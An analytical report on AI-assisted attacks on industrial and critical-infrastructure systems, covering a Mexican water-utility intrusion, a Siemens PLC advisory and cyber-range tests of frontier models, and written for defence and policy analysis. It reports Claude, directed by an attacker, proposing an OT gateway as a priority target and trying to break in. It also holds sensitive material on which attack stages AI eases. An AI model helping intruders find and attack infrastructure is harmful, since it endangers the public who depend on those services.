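The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between plant equipment and the office and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. The attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and hadn't asked Claude to look for them, but within hours of the break-in Claude had identified the gateway's purpose, classed it as valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target.

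Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation and made two rounds of automated attempts to get into the gateway, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. All of them failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 supplier bids among the material taken from the utility. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems or seen how the plant was operating.

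In the pump example, the attacker had access to a network but did not control a device. It isn't clear whether getting into the gateway would have let the attacker change the equipment or see little more than readings. Check Point Research considers the wider campaign financially motivated, and an attacker who wanted data to sell may have had no reason to stop a pump, except perhaps to demand a ransom.

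The most unusual feature of the case is that the AI suggested the industrial target. Jay Deen, an analyst at Dragos, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "rapidly interpreted an unfamiliar environment" without being given any industrial context. Many intruders get into a company's office network and never look for its industrial systems. If AI points those systems out, more intruders may try to enter them, including people who hadn't planned to.

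Recognising the gateway was still a fairly modest achievement, because its manufacturer publishes documentation that Claude could read. Knowing that a server connects to a water plant is also very different from knowing which value in a controller's memory would make the plant dangerous.

Some details of the wider campaign are disputed. Gambit counted nine government agencies among the victims, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* gives 11 government organisations in addition to the utility. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, but their denials don't concern the water utility. The commands recovered from the attacker's files make it unlikely that Gambit was mistaken about the whole campaign, though they are better evidence of what the attacker tried than of what happened inside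 each victim's network.

### Did AI add anything besides speed?

Dragos concluded in May 2026 that current AI models do not give attackers new abilities specific to industrial systems. The techniques used in Mexico were already well documented in public, but Dragos estimated that AI had reduced days or weeks of software development to hours. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program and kept revising it as the attacker reported what had and hadn't worked. Dragos also said it had not seen any real attacker use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously.

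This is a reasonable judgement about the techniques, but it understates how much AI helped this particular attacker. Dragos itself says that the attacker lacked industrial knowledge and that Claude supplied it. The attacker apparently didn't know what the gateway was for, as any engineer at the utility would have, so Claude did more than speed up the work.

WaterISAC, the organisation through which water utilities share information on threats, warns in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that AI widens the pool of people who can target industrial systems. But it says AI-enabled attacks are "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated". The Monterrey intrusion supports the warning only for the steps leading up to a plant's industrial systems, because the attacker never got far enough to show whether Claude could also make up for a lack of knowledge about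 pumps and controllers.

### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued advisory AA26-231A on Siemens controllers. Unidentified attackers were using internet scanning services to find controllers in the United States that were exposed or poorly separated from other networks. They then communicated with the controllers through scripts written with the help of AI and disguised as ordinary monitoring software. The most targeted sectors included manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food. Some of the targeted models are safety controllers.

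The scripts could read and change a controller's memory, and the agencies said the attackers had done both. The agencies weren't certain why. The attackers may have been studying the equipment, testing their tools or preparing to disrupt the equipment later. Overall, the agencies thought the attackers were probably getting ready to cause "operational effects".

The attackers therefore seem to have got further than the Monterrey attacker, who never reached a controller. But the agencies didn't say how many controllers the attackers changed, or whether those controllers were running a live process. The agencies described possible physical effects but didn't report that any had occurred.

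The agencies called the use of AI to write these scripts "an evolution in threat actor capabilities". They meant that AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to produce working tools for attacking industrial controllers. The flaws in the controllers were already known, and the attackers built their scripts from public information and freely available software. The agencies did not say how long the work took with AI or would have taken without it, so outsiders cannot judge how large the reduction was. Dragos' findings in Mexico also suggest that AI makes attack tools easier and faster to produce, though they mostly concern tools for office networks.

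The agencies didn't name a culprit or a country. According to Greig, they had said in July that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting several makes of controller, including Siemens. They described the new activity as part of a wider threat but didn't say the same hackers were behind it. The new activity may be connected to the summer's attacks on American water utilities, but there is no public proof.

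Fox Business' *US warns of active cyber threat targeting critical infrastructure* reports that, a day after the advisory, Siemens said it had detected neither an increase in attacks nor any previously unknown flaws in its industrial products. This is consistent with the agencies' warning, because they had warned about known flaws and a manufacturer may not learn what happens to a controller that a customer has connected to the internet. But Siemens' statement suggests that the number of attacks was not enormous.

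Later reports do not go beyond the agencies' findings. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Ampyx Cyber's *Siemens S7 PLC Advisory AA26-231A*, published on 22 October 2026, still calls the activity probing.

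Brian Proctor of Frenos was more alarmed. He told Greig that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half would be easy once the first was done. He is probably right about crude disruption, since attackers have stopped water pumps just by locking the owners out of their controllers, but making a process dangerous would be harder.

### AI agents and infrastructure operators in late 2026

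In November, Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks involving AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Industrial Cyber Brief's *Swiss agency confirms AI-assisted attacks breached critical infrastructure operators* (2026) adds that a third attack on an infrastructure operator failed and that there were no reports of major disruption. The victims remain unnamed, and governments often count banks and telephone companies as critical infrastructure, so it isn't publicly known whether any of the victims run industrial equipment.

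American agencies issued two further warnings in the following days. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) describes a guide to defending against software that uses AI to find flaws and break into networks. Attackers had already used such software against government bodies and infrastructure organisations. The FBI warned about automated attack campaigns that had been running since at least October. Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026) notes that people still directed them.

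These announcements suggest that AI-run intrusions are no longer rare experiments. They don't show that the intruders reached a plant's controls, and none reports a physical effect.

Criminals have made one claim that comes closer to physical equipment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. After breaking into an energy company, the intruders said they could remotely control the current drawn by electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

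If that was true, the criminals had control of many household devices through one company, similar to the hacked thermostats scenario in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But Anthropic attributes the claim to the criminals and doesn't say whether anyone tested it or how many chargers were involved. Extortionists also have a reason to exaggerate what they can do.

### How can investigators tell that AI was used?

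A controller responds to a command the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, and many older controllers keep no useful log. Investigators therefore usually need evidence from outside the plant to tell whether an attacker used AI.

| Case | Basis for saying attackers used AI | What outsiders can check | Furthest point reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's own records | Very little | Data stolen from office networks |
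| Monterrey, January 2026 | Files recovered from the attacker's servers | Findings by two security companies | Failed attempts to enter an industrial gateway |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Not explained by the agencies | Five agencies agree, but their evidence of AI use isn't public | Reading and changing controller memory |
| Swiss attacks, November 2026 | Confirmation by the Swiss cybersecurity agency | Very little, since the victims are unnamed | Break-ins at two infrastructure operators |

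An AI company can see evidence of AI use that the victim of an attack can't. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic saw thousands of requests, at times several per second, which is too fast for a person to type. It also saw that Claude was taking in far more data than it produced, a sign that it was analysing stolen information rather than chatting. The victims would have seen only the commands that reached their networks. They couldn't have identified AI use from the speed of those commands alone, because conventional automated tools can also send commands very quickly.

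Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. But it can monitor only its own models, and no AI company has a record of what attackers do with a model they download and run on their own computers. An attacker using a stolen account may also look like the account's legitimate owner.

The Mexican case came to light because the attacker left the evidence where Gambit could find it. Check Point Research says that attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI companies exposed every operation in its digest for March and April 2026. The victims' defences exposed none of them, because commands run by AI look much like those of a skilled person.

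Investigators sometimes have the attackers' code, as the American agencies apparently did in the Siemens case. AI-written code often contains tidy explanatory comments, but so does code by some human programmers, and an attacker can delete the comments. The agencies may have had stronger evidence that they couldn't publish, such as intelligence or information from an AI company. Since five agencies backed the advisory, they are probably right that the attackers used AI, but nobody else can confirm it.

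AI also makes it harder to identify attackers. Investigators have long treated sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an attack. Anthropic argues that this sign is no longer reliable, because individuals can now run campaigns that until recently needed several specialists. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates who used Claude to search network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Investigators who found a sophisticated attack on a power company today would therefore have less reason to assume that a government was behind it.

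### Hidden cases and exaggerated ones

Some uses of AI leave nothing for investigators to find. An attacker might ask a chatbot to explain a pump controller's manual, then carry out the attack by hand. The victim has little reason to investigate how the attacker learned to use the controller, because restoring it and blocking the attacker's access don't depend on knowing that. Victims may also keep quiet or deny that anything happened. Staff can also mistake an attack on industrial equipment for an ordinary fault, as they did at the smaller Polish heat plant, and then nobody will ask whether AI was used. There are therefore likely more cases than are publicly known, although a large physical effect would be hard to hide.

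Companies and news outlets have reasons to make the known cases sound more dramatic than they were. In its technical account of Monterrey, Dragos criticised the "fear and hype" around autonomous AI attacks and reported no evidence that the attacker had entered the control systems. Yet it promotes the full report as the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment". An attempt to enter is reasonably called an attack, but many readers would take the phrase to mean that the attacker got in. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, which is one of the measures it recommends in response.

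The press treated the Siemens advisory similarly. TechRadar claimed in the headline of *Hackers are using evolved capabilities in AI-generated malware* that hackers were hitting American infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale", although the agencies had given no measure of scale.

Anthropic's position is more mixed. Its reports can make Claude look powerful, and it uses them to encourage companies to adopt AI for defence, but they also include details that embarrass it, such as how easily attackers deceived Claude and how often Claude invented results. Anthropic says AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in its September report. It also says it chose the most notable cases, so this doesn't mean that AI runs most cyberattacks.

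The record may also understate the current danger, because the attackers in Anthropic's report on cyber operations up to August 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Their results don't show what attackers could do with Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on those two models in the operations it described and credits safeguards that restrict what they will do, though it may have missed some misuse.

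## How do AI agents perform in tests against industrial and well-defended networks?

Anthropic's reports describe what attackers did with its less capable models. Researchers test what the strongest models can do by building an imitation network, giving an AI agent a goal and watching how far it gets. By December 2026, agents had taken over a well-protected imitation office network without human help and moved a robotic arm in an industrial laboratory. No public test had pitted an agent against a working plant whose staff were trying to stop it.

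### What a cyber range measures

Early tests of AI hacking mostly used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a vulnerable server to find hidden text. These are easy to score because a program only has to check the text. But they usually involve a few machines that can all reach each other, and rarely include monitoring for intruders.

A cyber range is a network built for researchers to try attacks without harming real systems. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains why the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, began building its own ranges. A range can have several kinds of computer, firewalls between them and machines that don't help the agent get further into the network. The agent has to explore, recover from dead ends and use what it learns in one part of the network to get into another. In an industrial range,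 the builders can imitate a PLC and check whether the agent affected it, which capture-the-flag challenges don't do.

Testers usually report how many attempts reached the final goal and how many steps the agent completed on average. Both numbers depend on how much computing the testers allow. In spring 2026, AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and found that the best model was still improving at that limit. An agent that failed might have succeeded with more tokens.

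In AISI's early ranges, the agent also started with access to the network, so the tests didn't show whether it could get in, for example by tricking an employee into giving away a password. In the pump example, the agent would start inside the company's office network.

Good ranges are scarce. Ghanem suggested that this is partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real systems.

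### The British tests, April to December 2026

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

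Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a second range focused on industrial systems. It got stuck in the IT part, so, as AISI pointed out, the failure is little evidence of how it would handle industrial controls.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The research group Epoch AI explains that the name covered two versions, an early internal one and a much stronger one that went to selected organisations.

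With only ten attempts, an improvement from three successes to six could be luck. But no model had finished Cooling Tower before, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Models also improved on shorter tasks. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend, and they did so well on the longest tasks, which take experts up to 12 hours, that AISI could no longer measure their limits precisely.

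Both ranges were small and had no defenders. AISI therefore built harder ones in consultation with NCSC, the British cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger protections and, unlike the earlier ranges, no deliberately included way through.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

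| Reported | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones (office network) | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Cooling Tower (industrial) | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
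| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened office network) | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines used that time, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, which is still far less than a team of specialists would charge for two days' work.

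Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The newer model succeeded in all twelve attempts and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, a difference too large to be due to chance. Twelve successes don't prove that the newer model never fails, since a model that succeeded 80% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of twelve straight successes.

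### Zero Energy is not a power plant

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, it doesn't imitate an energy company. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network. This corresponds to network access, the first of the four outcomes in the pump example.

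The result matters for industrial sites because many attacks on them, including those behind the Ukrainian blackouts, began in the office network. An agent that can take over a well-run office network in a day could help more intruders reach the boundary of the plant, although it still could not get from there into a plant with a one-way link.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse requests to help with an attack. An ordinary customer would therefore find it much harder to get the same work out of them. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors how people use the models and further restricts high-risk accounts, so an attacker would have to avoid those checks for as long as the intrusion lasted.

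The network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one. Its computers had automatic protection, but there were no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

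According to Zorz, an error in setting up the range also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer computers meant to protect them. For an industrial site, this is probably the most important flaw in the test, because it let the models bypass part of the network's segmentation.

Zorz reports that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the models' results in the test. Real networks also contain forgotten computers and old software, which may confuse an intruder but can provide an easy way in.

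OpenAI rates the cyber capability of both models as "Critical", and AISI thinks its results support this rating. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is mainly evidence of the second ability. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they developed and tested their own ideas and built or repaired tools as needed. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

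### Do other tests of office networks agree?

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting company that sells cybersecurity services, tested how well 18 American and Chinese models could break into a network. Its report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), concludes that a leading model can carry out an entire intrusion into a real network by itself.

*Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos initially finished the test, but that a cheap harness, software that gives a model tools and manages its work, then closed the gap. A ranking of models may therefore be a poor guide to what attackers can do, because an attacker can combine a weaker model with a better harness. AISI's comparisons over time have the same problem, since a model that fails today may later succeed with a better harness.

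Varied ranges better show whether an agent can cope with an unfamiliar network. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that automatically built 1,148 networks based on 287 different attack chains. The agents had much more trouble sustaining an intrusion through several computers than making the first break-in. This fits AISI's April results, in which Mythos Preview usually got most of the way through The Last Ones but finished it less than a third of the time. The later results on Zero Energy suggest that the best models have since become much more persistent.

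Irregular, an AI security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, was more cautious than AISI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* warns that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but says the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In AISI's tests, the same model took over a network that AISI also called hardened. "Hardened" has no standard definition, so Irregular's targets may have been more difficult to break into. It may also have mattered that Zero Energy had no security team and that AISI's runs were long. Both results can be right, but it would be unwise to conclude from them that GPT-6 Astra can break into any well-defended network.

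### An industrial laboratory with real equipment

In October 2026, Booz Allen published the most realistic public test of AI against industrial equipment so far. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that stood in for a factory. The lab had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, and was divided into zones like a working plant.

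Booz Allen told the models where each part of the network began and ended, but gave them no engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. The models met all eight goals Booz Allen had set. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control network. In the last test, a model found a robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

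Booz Allen's models caused a physical effect, the third of the four outcomes, which goes well beyond anything investigators have confirmed in a real attack that used AI. The attacker in Monterrey never got past an industrial gateway. But although the models met each of the eight goals, they did not necessarily succeed on every attempt, and the 16-minute figure comes from a single run.

A person had to approve any physical action before it happened, so the test involved a human decision at the point where a real attack would become dangerous. This rule was a sensible precaution and doesn't mean that the models needed technical help.

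The models also reached the systems that operators depend on, and one took over the control-room display. That model found that a single compromised system connected it to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified, and recognised that it could send them commands while making "the operator screens lie". In the tank example, the shutdown system and the relief valve would have to protect against this combination of commands and false displays.

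Ordinary defences such as firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a setting on the equipment blocked a motor from starting remotely. Pogorelec reports that the models often found another way when blocked, and Townsend also notes that they adapted. Conventional malware, by contrast, can do only what its developers prepared it to do. The 2016 attack in Ukraine, for example, failed to disable protective relays partly because its tool contained errors that nobody corrected in time.

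Booz Allen also reported that a model recognised a protective relay as critical to safety and worked out a possible way to take it over under the right conditions. Finding a possible route falls short of disabling the relay, and even disabling one relay in a laboratory would be far easier than overcoming the many protections on a power grid.

A skilled engineer could have used most of the techniques, but a single run saved time by combining work that had previously taken several specialists days. Dragos reached a similar conclusion about the intrusion in Monterrey.

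Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result, since its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises industrial security services and mentions the Chantilly laboratory as a selling point. This is no reason to doubt that the arm moved, but the company chose the equipment, goals and protections, and a laboratory with stricter network segmentation might have given a less dramatic result.

### Planning an attack and helping a person with one

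Frenos, which sells industrial security products, tested AI models on planning attacks, with no equipment involved. According to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), Frenos researchers gave ten models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to work out how to achieve particular objectives. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan.

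Three models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts, and the others did far worse. Three more that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time, and the best model with freely downloadable weights scored 36.2%. Frenos didn't name any of the models, so outsiders can't check the results or compare them with AISI's. They also can't tell whether some of the low scores came from models refusing to help.

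Frenos gave the models a fairly simple harness, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said a better one could have improved their results. But Frenos also gave them information that a real attacker would have had to collect first. A plan can be correct on paper and still fail when a controller rejects a command, as happened in Booz Allen's laboratory. The agent then has to find out what went wrong without alerting anyone.

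Other experiments tested how AI could assist a person. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 1 September 2026) reports on a study that found Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking the kinds of PLC that water utilities use. This is evidence about AI as a tool, the first of the three roles described earlier. It doesn't show that Claude could choose a utility, break in and disrupt the water supply without a person directing it.

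Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, have used Claude to imitate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant so that they could improve its defences. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says that this took far less time with Claude than it usually does. Here too, the people in charge were specialists who knew how such plants work and could correct Claude if it misunderstood the process. The attacker in Monterrey apparently couldn't have done that.

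### Would a security team have stopped them?

In AISI's tests, no one could disconnect a computer, cancel a stolen login or shut off the link between office and plant, as security staff can in practice. AISI also noted in its April results that models faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so they had no incentive to avoid detection.

Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that a CISA red team, which imitates attackers with permission, got into the networks of a water facility and a government organisation. Staff at the water facility quickly detected the intruders and stopped them from going further. The government organisation's security tools raised alerts, but its staff failed to act on them. The attackers were human, so the exercise is not direct evidence about AI. But it shows that alert staff can stop intruders who are already in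 a network from reaching its important systems.

Avoiding detection seems to be among the skills in which AI has improved least. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 52% for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. In vulnerability research and exploitation, Astra scored 100%, up from Sol's 85%. If that pattern holds outside the tests, the newest agents may be much better at breaking in but not much harder to detect.

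Detecting an attack helps only if someone has time to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for an alert team to intervene even if the team didn't start until the next morning. The 16-minute run in Booz Allen's laboratory would leave almost no time for a person to investigate an alarm. A small water utility with one operator might not see the alarm until the agent had finished.

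*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that attacking agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time in networks that didn't respond to them, and argues that unchanging test networks are becoming less challenging for the best agents. It proposes adding AI defenders, which would benefit from the same advances in AI as the attackers. Such a test would measure which side gains more from those advances.

ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* says that Booz Allen's measures against AI attackers cut the attackers' success by more than 95% in testing. Booz Allen sells products for this purpose and ran the tests itself, so the result needs independent confirmation. AISI would be well placed to provide it because it has no security product to sell. AISI did build the Zero Energy range with SpecterOps, a security company that offers similar ranges to other customers,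 according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*, but NCSC also reviewed the design.

### Real plants and working safety systems

An agent can fail in a test range without consequences. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and the researchers could reset the range after each failure. In a real plant, a failed attempt might trip the shutdown system and lead the owner to change passwords or disconnect the network, so an attacker who needed several tries might get only one.

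Plants also differ in ways that their networks don't reveal, such as what temperature would damage a furnace or which of several hundred pumps a hospital depends on. Booz Allen gave its models no documents, which made for a good test of exploring an unfamiliar network, but making a robotic arm move doesn't require that kind of knowledge. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine spent months studying particular companies. No public test has measured how much of that work an agent could do at a plant it had never seen.

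The published results also don't show any agent defeating a working safety system on a real process. The arm in Chantilly moved with human approval, and moving is its normal function. The Triton attackers failed to defeat such a system even after about a year inside the refinery's networks.

None of these tests included cars, aircraft or medical devices, which raise different problems. For example, we can't infer from an agent's success in a factory laboratory whether it could find a way from an airliner's maintenance systems to its flight controls.

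The tests also don't measure whether an agent could keep a service down. Repair crews in Ukraine drove out and switched the equipment to manual within hours, but a test range has no such crews. GovAI's blackout scenario depends on many coordinated attacks and a long outage, but AISI and Booz Allen each tested attacks on one network at a time, and their tests ended when the agent reached its goal.

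Researchers can't ethically try to cause lasting damage at a plant that people depend on. They could learn more from a retired plant, much as the US Department of Homeland Security bought an old Boeing 757 to practise on. Such a test would need the original safety equipment in working order and experienced operators in the control room who don't know when the attack will begin.

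## Which parts of an attack does AI make easier, and which does it leave hard?

Past attacks had many requirements in common, and there is some published evidence on how much AI helps with most of them. As of December 2026, it supports roughly these ratings:

| Requirement | What AI has changed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Little for exposed devices, more for industrial systems inside a network | Whether AI can tell which targets matter |
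| Entering office networks | A great deal | How agents fare against alert security staff |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | A great deal for exploiting, less clearly for finding | How far results from ordinary software apply to controllers |
| Understanding the process | Something, in small simulated processes | How agents would cope with a whole plant and its operators |
| Testing on matching equipment | Less time, but the same need for equipment | How much testing crude attacks need |
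| Getting past independent safety systems | Nothing demonstrated | Almost everything |
| Acting on many sites at once | Less work per site | Whether agents could coordinate without detection |

### Finding targets and breaking in

Finding exposed controllers was easy before AI, because scanning services already listed them. AI helps more with working out what a device is and how to use it. After the Monterrey intrusion, in which Claude identified a gateway the attacker hadn't asked about, Dragos wrote that AI had made OT "more visible to adversaries already operating within IT". Choosing a target that matters is harder, because a scan may show a controller's model but not whether a hospital depends on the pump it controls.

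The evidence that AI makes attacks easier is strongest for office networks, which agents have taken over in tests and attackers have entered with AI's help. Experts still disagree about well-defended networks, but attackers may not need to enter those. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell, a former CISA official now at the security company Finite State. He expects AI mainly to increase the volume and pace of "run-of-the-mill attacks", and says much of what he has seen in OT required nothing new.

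When an attacker needs a software flaw, someone has to find it and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and judged the model a major advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used the model to secure their software, so the 21 organisations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

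Unlike curl, some exposed industrial controllers have critical flaws that have been public for years, so an attacker may only need to write the exploit, which is where AI has improved most. Rare equipment also used to be safer because it was too much trouble to study. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that it is now practical for attackers to work on a system that only one organisation uses, because it takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM".

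*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing exploit to another model of controller from the same manufacturer. Adapting an exploit would probably cost more for many controllers, but a few hundred dollars is cheap compared with hiring a specialist.

### Understanding an unfamiliar process

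An intruder who can send commands to a controller still has to know what those commands will do. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports Dragos' finding that in 2025 several state-aligned groups copied configuration and alarm files and identified engineers' workstations to learn how plants' control systems behaved. The groups would have had little reason to do this if access alone were enough to cause the effects they wanted.

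AI models are good at reading such files. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks involving digital substations, which use networked computers to control and protect part of the power grid. Without specialised tools, the best model, GPT-5.1, succeeded on about 96% of the tasks with configuration files but 60% of those with a live device. With tools designed for substation equipment, it succeeded on 98% of the live tasks, so much of the difficulty came from lacking the right tools. The live device was software in a test environment with no grid attached, so success meant changing its settings rather than causing a blackout.

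*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a physical process by connecting four commercial controllers to simulated tanks and heaters. Agents started with network access to a controller and a description of the process, but had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which of its values mattered. In 75 of 240 runs (31%), an agent put the simulated process into a harmful state chosen by the researchers and kept it there for the required time.

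Most failures happened at two points. In 98 runs, the agent never read valid data from the controller. In another 62, it changed a relevant value but couldn't sustain the intended effect. In a matched set of runs, more detailed process readings raised the success rate from 44% to 64% among agents that had already changed a relevant value. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise plants not to give people permission to change a process just because they need to monitor it.

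They also argue that attackers no longer need to know everything about a target beforehand, because a capable agent can learn some of it by interacting with the controller. The results support this for a small process, but the researchers told the agents what harmful state to aim for, and no operators were watching while the agents experimented.

### Testing on matching equipment

Forescout's experiment ended with Claude ruining the controller. In a laboratory, this means buying a new one. At a plant, the same mistake would alert the owner and might stop the process before the attacker was ready. Stuxnet's creators reportedly avoided this problem by practising on similar centrifuges.

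AI shortens this preparation more than it reduces the need for equipment. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain the devices or study technical manuals. A model can read the manuals in minutes, but it can't supply physical equipment such as a furnace.

An experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory shows the same division. The laboratory estimated that Claude helped it reconstruct an attack on a model water treatment plant in three hours instead of several weeks. But the laboratory already had the model plant and the experts, and Anthropic acknowledged that neither organisation could have done the experiment without the other. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025. Newer models would probably need less expert help, but the researchers would still need a system to test on.

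A lack of test equipment hinders precise sabotage more than crude disruption. The attackers who locked American water utilities out of their controllers in July 2026 didn't need to know exactly how each pump would respond.

### Independent safety systems

No public case or test shows AI getting past a working safety system that is separate from the ordinary controls. The closest was a test in Booz Allen's laboratory, where a model worked out a possible route to a protective relay but didn't disable the relay.

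The PLCBench controllers had some protective logic, but it ran on the same devices that the agents were allowed to change. We can therefore infer little from the successful runs about a safety system with its own sensors and processor. The runs do show why that separation matters. Zhou and colleagues recommend that safety mechanisms for serious hazards not rely on data that an intruder could change through the ordinary controller.

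This obstacle may become easier to overcome for some protections than for others. Safety controllers run software, and AI is getting better at exploiting software flaws. Mechanical protections such as relief valves are the least likely to weaken as models improve, because they have no software for AI to exploit.

### Many sites at once

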